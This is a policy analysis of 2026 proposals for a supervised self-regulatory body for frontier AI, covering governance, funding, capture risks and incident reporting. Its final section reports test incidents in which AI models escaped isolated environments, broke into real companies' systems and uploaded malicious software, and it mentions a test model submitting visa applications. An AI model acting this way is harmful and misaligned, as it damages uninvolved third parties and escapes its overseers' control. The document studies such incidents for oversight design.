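Under Google's proposal, audits would first cover developers' procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models would come later, once common standards existed. In the first stage, each developer would therefore write the standard its auditors applied, so a developer with a lax framework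 could pass easily.

The audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, and developers could respond to the findings before the auditors finalized them. Confidentiality makes sense for trade secrets and security flaws, but it would leave the public with little way to judge whether the FARO was doing its job.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA in his July 14 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but he published it as a personal statement after months of briefing US officials, rival developers and European governments. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

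Hassabis puts more weight on testing models than Google's paper does. Developers would share a new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write secret ones so nobody could train a model to pass them.

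Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis sets no date for this change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

He would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. The rules could cover foreign models and models that anyone can download, but would exempt startups and universities working below the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. That power would be unusual for a standards body, since an agreement among competitors to slow down would normally raise antitrust concerns.

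Hassabis covers incidents in one sentence, where he asks developers to help the body fix "any critical post-release vulnerabilities". This would apply if, for example, users found a way around a released model's safeguards. It does not obviously apply to a stolen model, or to one that causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

### Thomas's revision and the Treasury plan

By July 30 Thomas had changed several parts of his design. Members would elect the industry directors instead of getting one seat each, and independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. A new independent director would need majority support from both the industry directors and the sitting independents. Funding would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power instead of from fees on developers. The levy would help pay for engineers, who Thomas thinks might cost about $1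 million a year each.

He also gave up on a completely new agency because creating one could take years. The supervisor would instead build on CAISI's testing staff and stay in the Commerce Department, but separate from NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate. The supervisor could order the organization to propose a rule by a deadline, as FERC can with NERC, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate.

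The July design is the most detailed on enforcement. Auditors would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. The audits would also cover models that developers use only internally. The organization would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle the most serious ones, including large fines and the suspension of a released model.

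Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. A US cloud company could offer a closed foreign model only if the organization had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of approved versions of models that anyone can download, and a US company using one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could get around these controls, but he expects them to cover most business use.

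Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan is much less clear because the administration has not published it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the new regulator would answer to the SEC. It also reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) says the regulator would answer to a Treasury official instead. The plan may have changed between the July and September accounts, or one of them may be wrong.

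Bessent's plan would let Wall Street firms help set safety standards alongside the AI companies. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so some potential victims would have a say. But Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, since it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Plans for release day

| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July | Bessent plan, July |
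|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers above a size threshold | Developers of frontier models | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks | US developers of models above 10²⁶ training calculations | Not public |
| Payer | Developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Sellers of computing power | Undecided |
| Board | One seat per member, plus independents | Independents and industry | Independent majority | Independent majority; elected industry seats | Not public |
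| Supervising agency | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Federal, not named | New Commerce agency built from CAISI | SEC or a Treasury official; accounts differ |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Not spelled out | Only after the voluntary stage | Yes | Unclear |
| Duties on incidents | None specified | Report incidents; have response plans | Help fix critical flaws after release | None specified; safety officers can flag risks | None reported |

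The published designs concentrate on what happens before a model's release, probably because the companies most wanted a predictable way to get their models to market that summer. Google goes furthest on incidents. It wants a national framework that includes incident reporting, and it would have the FARO verify that developers have response plans before they release a model. But it describes no center that would take reports at any hour, warn other developers or coordinate containment, so the FARO could check a developer's plan for model theft yet have no role in responding to one.

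Under Thomas's proposal, each developer would appoint a safety officer, and the officers would form a committee that could take emerging risks straight to the organization's board. He borrowed the idea from a technical committee at NERC. This is the closest his design comes to an incident channel. The committee could spot a pattern across several companies, but it would not replace staff on a 24-hour watch.

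Testing can also cause an incident. During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A body that waits for developers to submit finished models would learn of such a break-in only if someone told it. Audits of internal models might reveal the weak controls that allowed the break-in, but probably not while it was still under way.

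A testing body would still be useful in an emergency. Its staff would already know the model, could hold security clearances, and would have enough computing power to reproduce a failure, which is most of what they would need to judge an incident's severity. But there would be no duty to report quickly and no one responsible for acting on the report.

The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, had earlier suggested copying NERC. For incidents, NERC is the better template in at least two ways: it runs a threat-sharing center, the E-ISAC, and it can send alerts that companies must answer. Among the 2026 designs, Google's cites NERC as a precedent and Thomas's borrows its technical committee and deadline power, but neither adopts the E-ISAC or the alerts.

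### Agencies, licensed auditors and a standards board

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, because the agency could block dangerous models from the day it opened. Under Hassabis's plan, no one could block a model until after a voluntary stage. An agency would also avoid the constitutional objections to private enforcement. Its disadvantages are government pay and the president's control over its leaders, which led Thomas to favor a private body.

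In a June policy paper, OpenAI proposed building federal oversight around CAISI's expertise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the *Financial Times* for a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Such a forum could reach developers outside the United States, but it would take longer to negotiate than a domestic body.

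A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would rely on licensed private auditors. Similarly, California's SB 813 would have a state commission license private organizations to verify AI companies in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that the Californian scheme would be voluntary for companies, so it would not stop them from competing on speed at the expense of safety. He also thinks the commission would know too little, because developers would have no direct role in setting its standards.

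Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants standards to be written independently of both the companies and the White House. He points out that developers already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models, but that no independent party checks whether they followed their own procedures. An independent board would write the standard, and a corps of auditors would verify that each developer met it.

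His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a standards committee in London, which operated as a club for about 25 years. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that funded it, and its members left their firms to work full-time. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

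This precedent also shows why a private board needs a government behind it. The club reformed after the SEC refused to recognize its rules, and companies must follow the standards because governments require them to. If the US government will not do the same for AI, developers could ignore even good standards from the board. The plan also does little for containment, since auditors verify what a developer has already done and cannot order it to switch off a model.

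### Much praise and few commitments

Hassabis's plan drew praise from people who rarely agree. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box also supported it. Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the framework "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

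The praise came with little commitment. Clark's company still wanted a federal agency, and Altman had his own international plan. The three companies agreed on outside testing but not on whether a private body or the government should make the final decision on a release. That disagreement matters more in an incident than in routine testing, because a developer willing to share a model for review may still resist an order to withdraw it.

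AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for a fixed date on which testing would change from voluntary to mandatory. Without one, developers could keep arguing, plausibly, that the tests needed more work, since the tests would change as often as every quarter. NERC's history supports his position, since grid standards stayed voluntary until after a major blackout.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) objects to giving self-regulation the main role. He argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organizations can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would accept part of this, since his design depends on a strong supervisor, but he and Steele differ over who should write most of the rules.

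Other critics worry about companies outside the leading group. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would not keep many rivals out. This argument is reasonable for a company training such a model from scratch, but less convincing for a small company that wants to adapt a downloadable one.

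Some opponents thought any new oversight would slow the United States down. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, accused America of "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also publicly objected to new AI regulation, and their objections seem to have had the most influence.

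### From a stalled order to a task force

As of early December 2026, no supervised self-regulatory organization for frontier AI exists. The administration considered creating one and then left the next step to the companies.

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity at the start of June. He had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but the technology industry and other White House officials resisted.

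The order does contain one part of an incident system. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it told the Treasury and three security bodies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, the clearinghouse can help confirm the flaw and distribute a patch. Developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse does not handle cases where a model escapes its developer's control.

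In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of later reporting, attributes the delay to objections from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

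The president's position hardened on September 14, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for such cooperation in September.

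The three companies call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to run it without government oversight. It would therefore lack the supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it had not opened by early December.

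SAFA plans to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, which is more than most of the earlier designs offered. It would also accredit auditors and support outside testing before release. 李 reports that the organizers disagree about whether SAFA should run tests itself, because CAISI already does some of this work but may not have the resources for all of it. They do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, so an incident at one of those developers could fall outside the new reporting rules.

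On September 29 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations without saying what they might contain. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

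Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. The name follows his order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, in Trump's first term.

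The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicted that Clayton would implicitly give the six companies the go-ahead to form their own self-regulatory organization. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected the organization to set standards for both safety and incident response. He wanted it to work with the task force on procedures for notifying the government of major incidents. He also proposed a class of members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public interest groups, who would advise on standards and could complain to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

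The task force adopted its charter on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

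The task force has also taken on incident reporting, which the summer's proposals mostly left out. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The warning may speed up reports of incidents that would become public anyway. But unless Michael's system has a firewall between reporting and enforcement, the warning may discourage companies from reporting incidents they could keep quiet, because the officials who want the reports are also threatening consequences.

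## How much influence a dozen paying members would have

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk displeasing any one of them. Thomas estimates that a compulsory body for AI would have "perhaps, a dozen", and SAFA, the planned voluntary one, has three founders. Each member would therefore provide a far larger share of the budget and hold a far larger share of the votes. FINRA faces suspicion even with thousands of paying members. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors.

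### What one refusal would cost

Suppose an AI body spends $150 million a year and employs 100 engineers at $1 million each, the figure Thomas uses as a benchmark. The engineers take two thirds of the budget, leaving $50 million for investigators, computing, offices and a 24-hour watch. These figures are illustrative. The table shows what happens if one member does not pay.

| | 3,000 equal payers | 12 equal payers | 12 payers charged by revenue, one with 40% |
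|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fee | $50,000 | $12.5 million | $60 million |
| Share of the budget lost | 0.03% | 8.3% | 40% |
| Left after paying the engineers | $49.95 million | $37.5 million | $10 million short |
| Extra cost to each other payer of filling the gap | About $17 | About $1.1 million | About $5.5 million on average |

If one of 3,000 payers refuses to pay, the body loses enough to fund about two and a half weeks of one engineer's time. If one of 12 equal payers refuses, the loss equals a quarter of what the body spends on everything except engineers. If the member that refuses accounts for 40% of the revenue, the body cannot pay all its engineers even if it closes every other department. The remaining members could fill the gap, but their fees would rise by two thirds, and some would probably urge the body to settle with the company that refused.

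If a law makes fees compulsory, members can't simply refuse to pay. A member could still challenge the fee formula in court, as Churchill Downs did with the racing authority, or lobby for a smaller budget. In a voluntary body, a member can carry out a threat to stop paying, because nobody can collect the money. The White House accord of September did not change this. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, points out that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

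The body could also lose money without a dispute with any member. If it charged a fixed percentage of revenue and its largest member's revenue halved, it would lose $30 million. Congress could avoid this by fixing the total fees and dividing them among the payers, as it did for the PCAOB.

In either case, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the missing $60 million a year for two and a half years, which gives the body time to win a lawsuit. FINRA got its reserve by selling Nasdaq, but an AI body would have to collect one from its members, for instance by charging double in its first year. Frontier developers could afford that, since they already spend billions of dollars on computing power. They are also rich enough that a member would gain little from withholding its fee except influence.

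### Who should pay instead?

Member fees, which Google and Hassabis favour, protect a body from Congress's yearly budget fights but make it depend on its largest members. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, proposes that the law require the funding and that an independent party administer it. The body's leaders would then never have to ask a developer for money, though they would still know which members provided most of it.

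In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the "issuer-pays" model of credit ratings. A bank that wants to sell bonds pays a rating agency to grade how likely buyers are to get their money back. Investors rely on the grade, but the bank can try another agency if it dislikes the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, which then collapsed in value. A handful of investment banks supplied much of this business, so an agency that was strict with one of them risked losing the fees from many deals.

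The comparison fits a single compulsory body less well, because a developer that dislikes its verdict cannot pay a different one instead. Google's plan relies on outside audit firms, and the comparison would fit it better if each developer hired its own, because an auditor with only a dozen possible clients would have a strong reason to please them all. The body could prevent this by assigning the auditors and paying them from the common budget.

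Thomas's newer plan charges companies that sell computing power and lets them pass the cost on to customers. Thomas argues that everyone who runs AI on US infrastructure would then contribute, including users of foreign and downloadable models, and that no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. A 0.15% levy on $100 billion of computing sales would raise the $150 million.

He would also set upper and lower limits by law, as a percentage of spending on computing. If the limits were 0.1% and 0.2%, the same sales would bring in between $100 million and $200 million. The lower limit would protect the body from both a hostile supervisor and the industry, since neither could push its income below the cost of its engineers. The PCAOB had no such protection when its budget was cut.

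However, the largest sellers of computing power are also involved in frontier AI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run the biggest cloud businesses, and Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* noted the "familiar investors" behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud company with a third of the market would owe $50 million, nearly as much as the dominant developer in the table. The levy would therefore shift leverage from developers that rent computing power to the cloud companies they rent it from. Congress would also have to decide whether to tax computing power that a company supplies to itself. If it exempted this, a developer with its own data centers could train a model without paying the levy.

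Nguyen and colleagues would divide the money by purpose. "Neutral, non-industry money" would pay for the standards that define a safe or properly tested model. Industry money would pay for shared test equipment, perhaps built through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Separate institutions would evaluate the models, such as RAND, a research organization with experience of classified work, working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Each developer would commit to several years of funding in the same contract that grants access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

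This would take away the developers' financial leverage over the standards, which are probably the cheapest part to fund. If writing them took a tenth of the illustrative budget, it would cost $15 million a year. But somebody has to supply that money every year, and a foundation that loses interest can do as much damage as an angry member. A foundation with shares in a developer would not be neutral. The developers would also keep some influence through the shared tools, because a standard is hard to apply if the tools cannot measure what it covers. And a lesson from an incident would have to pass through three institutions before it changed a test.

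Public appropriations would replace the companies' funding of the body. But Congress and the president would then have a chance each year to underfund it, and the companies could lobby them to do so. Pay is another obstacle, because ordinary federal salary rules would stop an agency from offering engineers $1 million each even if Congress appropriated $100 million for them.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he likes about an SRO, including industry fees and freedom from those salary rules, but he says it has never done so. He is right that Congress has never granted all of these features together, but it has come closer than he suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales, though its salaries are nowhere near $1 million. So a public agency does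 not have to depend on appropriations, and deciding to fund a regulator with industry money does not settle whether it should be private.

### Two votes short of a majority

Giving each member a seat, as in Thomas's April plan, would put 12 industry governors on the board. Under his July rule that independents outnumber industry governors by two or three, the board would have 26 or 27 seats, which he considers too large to be effective. If the members instead elected five governors, adding eight independents would make a board of 13. Elections would also make it harder for one company to push through rules that suit only itself.

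The smaller board would work better, but it would not be harder for the industry to win over. If the industry governors vote together, they need two independents for a majority on a board of 13, on a board of 27, and on FINRA's board, which Thomas says has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Only a wider margin of independents over industry governors would change this. With five industry governors and 11 independents, the industry would need four independent votes.

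Two is not many, given how independent governors can change over time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. Thomas's appointment rule might encourage this drift, because three of the five industry governors could block anyone they expected to be difficult. Thomas reasonably wants independents whom the industry respects, but the rule also favours people who have never clashed with a developer.

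If each of the 12 members could vote on all five industry seats, any seven that agreed could fill them all. Companies linked by investment might make up much of that majority. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If all five companies were members, they would have five of the 12 votes, although the two groups compete and would often disagree.

Congress could limit the problem by giving each member one vote instead of five. Any three members that agreed on a candidate would then be sure of a seat, so a bloc of seven could not keep the other five from winning one. Congress could also treat a company and its large investors as a single voter. NERC similarly counts a company and its affiliates as one member within a segment, but an ordinary definition of "affiliate" would probably not cover two developers linked by a minority investment.

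Admitting or excluding a company would also matter more than at FINRA, because each member would have a twelfth of the votes. Thomas therefore wants the supervising agency to set the membership threshold. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy agrees in the Washington Examiner that members should not control the threshold.

### Few experts without ties

Filling the independent seats may be harder than designing the elections. FINRA can find plenty of people who understand stockbroking and have no business tie to a broker, but Nguyen and colleagues expect people who can run scientifically valid tests on frontier models to be the scarcest resource, because that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or hope to work for one.

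The government has already struggled with this at CAISI. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run the center because that person had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who took the job instead, resigned after about three months. CAISI also seems to have lost influence in disputes within the administration, so expertise was not its only problem. But an AI body that rejected everyone who had worked in the industry would have very few candidates.

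Thomas wants governors with good judgement who are used to challenging powerful companies, as activist investors are, and thinks they do not need to be eminent scientists. This makes the board easier to fill but more dependent on its staff when a developer offers a technical excuse. Thomas would also borrow some members of the committees that draft the rules from the developers.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a separate profession of evaluators, with stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules. Gondwe also wants limits on movement between the regulator and the companies. Training such people takes years, so the first staff would need a looser rule. The body could bar a developer's former employees from working on that developer's cases for a few years. Because of the cross-investment, the rule should also cover the developer's largest investors.

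### Are twelve companies easier to watch?

Thomas accepts that a dozen members with "outsized political and cultural influence" would need strong checks, including whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to intervene. But he also sees an advantage in small numbers, because an agency could watch each of a dozen developers closely. Madoff, by contrast, could hide among thousands of brokers, and SEC commissioners struggle to follow all the rule changes that SROs propose.

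Having only a few companies to watch should help an agency notice a reckless release, but it is less clear that it would help the agency notice a corrupted regulator. The PCAOB had only four very large audit firms to watch, yet the leaks to KPMG went on for almost two years. Close oversight of a few companies also brings the same officials and executives together repeatedly, which can make the officials more sympathetic to the companies.

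Thomas also expects rivals to want one another policed. Every rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company should usually gain from enforcing it. This argument works well for rules that affect companies differently. For example, a developer that has already paid for strong protection against model theft would want its competitors to pay too.

Rivalry between members is a weaker check when all of them would rather avoid a rule, such as a duty to publish embarrassing incidents. A small group can then cooperate more easily against the public. Twelve companies form 66 pairs, so each can keep track of all the others, while 3,000 form about 4.5 million. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, yet they used the telephone to punish anyone who competed too hard. Cross-investment weakens the check further, because a company that owns part of a rival loses money if the rival has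 to withdraw a model.

Finally, Thomas points out that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. An SRO's proposals would go out for public comment, so outsiders could at least object. That would be an improvement on the summer of 2026, when two executives' private objections reportedly helped stall a draft executive order. But companies could still lobby the White House, and SRO members would do much of their bargaining in committees before a proposal became public. Thomas is therefore probably wrong that the formal process would replace hidden lobbying.

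### Supplement or substitute

Thomas's three arguments all assume a capable agency above the SRO. Graham Steele doubts that policymakers should build the system around an SRO. He asks who gets to decide when and how companies deploy AI models, and warns against locking in an arrangement that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his view that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot substitute for one.

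FINRA's history supports Steele, because FINRA has never regulated brokers alone. The SEC can act against brokers directly, and much of the enforcement in the Nasdaq scandal came through the Justice Department and private lawsuits. The Cato Institute, which is much friendlier to private regulators than Steele is, also describes the SEC as the system's "public backstop."

Frontier AI has much less government regulation for a self-regulatory body to supplement. CAISI cannot compel companies to report incidents, and Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. A copy of FINRA for AI would therefore be the main regulator from its first day, whatever its founders intended, and Steele thinks such bodies should not have that role.

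Thomas's design partly addresses this objection because his supervising agency could write rules and sue developers itself. But the agency would need the right staff to use those powers. If all 100 engineers worked for the SRO, the agency would have to trust the SRO when it said that a model was safe or that an incident was minor. Moving 20 of them to the agency would cost $20 million a year at market pay. That is a small amount for an independent check, but the agency would need an exemption from federal salary rules to pay it.

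Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Congress should create a new expert agency. They borrow the idea of debt from software engineering, where quick fixes make every later change harder. Washington has built up a similar debt, they say, by stretching laws written for other industries and purposes to cover new technology. Congress also never dealt with the problems in the markets that AI relies on, such as cloud computing and data. This matters for an SRO because a few companies dominate the cloud business and have invested in AI developers, and no rule for electing its board would change that.

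### Who outside could tell?

People outside FINRA can sometimes catch it being lenient because brokers leave public records, just as dealers' quotes exposed the missing odd eighths. In a recent example that Kahn describes, SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, examined the first year of FINRA's restricted-firm rule and found that FINRA had not applied it to any firm. Using public information on customer complaints, regulatory actions and brokers who came from expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought qualified. SLCG has a commercial interest in such disputes, but other researchers can check its list.

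Nobody could make that kind of list under Google's plan, because the audit reports on developers would be confidential. Nguyen and colleagues would publish unclassified ratings, keep some findings between the evaluators and the developer, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. Gondwe wants public summaries of audits, with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets. Either would be better than publishing nothing, but a rating or summary gives a conclusion without most of the evidence, so outsiders might not learn that it was too generous until after the model had caused harm.

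Having only a dozen members would make biased enforcement harder to detect. Researchers can compare how FINRA treats hundreds of large and small firms, but if one of 12 AI developers has five violations and the others have one each, it may be careless, unlucky or unpopular. Incidents would also be harder to anonymize. NERC can describe an attack on an unnamed utility without revealing much, whereas journalists would soon work out which of 12 developers had lost a model. The AI body would therefore have good reasons to publish very little, and it could cite them even if its members had captured it.

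People who can see the confidential records would have to do most of the detection. An employee might report that managers had buried a case, which is why Thomas's whistleblower protections matter. Congress could also give its audit office, GAO, the right to read the body's files. GAO could then compare the incidents developers reported with those known to CAISI, security companies and victims, and publish how many the body had missed or rated too low. That count would reveal any pattern of leniency without naming a developer.

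Hoefer proposes that any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. The body would have to show that it had improved security and had not become "a cartel for the largest labs". The deadline would give Congress a reason to demand that evidence, but members who wanted no regulator would only have to persuade Congress not to renew the system.

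## A frontier AI incident taken through the template

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but an incident response body would still have had a lot of work to do. The companies had no part in the tests, some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months, and several developers had used the same outside tester.

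### What happened in the tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into an imaginary company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They usually turn off the safeguards that stop a released model from attacking anyone, so the test computers should have no internet connection. In tests that an outside company, Irregular, provided to Anthropic, Meta and Google, some of the computers were connected by mistake, and models looking for the imaginary company attacked real companies.

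OpenAI's case became public first. Unlike in Anthropic's case, the models first escaped from an environment that really was isolated, then entered Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
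| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing about 141,000 test runs and stops all its cyber tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident in its own tests |
| August 5 | Meta discloses a break-in |
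| September 18 | Google confirms three break-ins from May |

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it during the hour or so before the repository's security removed it.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. According to a longer assessment it published in September, staff found more test runs with internet access while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Those runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It says it has now notified everyone affected.

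Google took longer to go public. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed its cases about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. A Google executive said the company had contacted the affected organizations. Google's model stopped when it identified the organizations as real.

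Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a report once it finished investigating, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The UK institute had given its models internet access on purpose. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that some of these models acted against real people and organizations, and that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

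### Who had to be told

A summary of the reporting laws that METR (2026) updated in July gives these recipients and deadlines:

| Rules | In force | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
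| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an imminent danger within 24 hours.

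Of the state laws, only SB 53 was in force that summer, and it probably didn't cover most of these cases. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count without any injury, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's case comes closer because its models broke out of their environment, though the law would still require deception.

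New York's law won't change this much, because it uses California's definition, and its faster 72-hour deadline is of little use if the incident doesn't qualify. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the 72 hours start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay the deadline by investigating further.

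IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the law. After a first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

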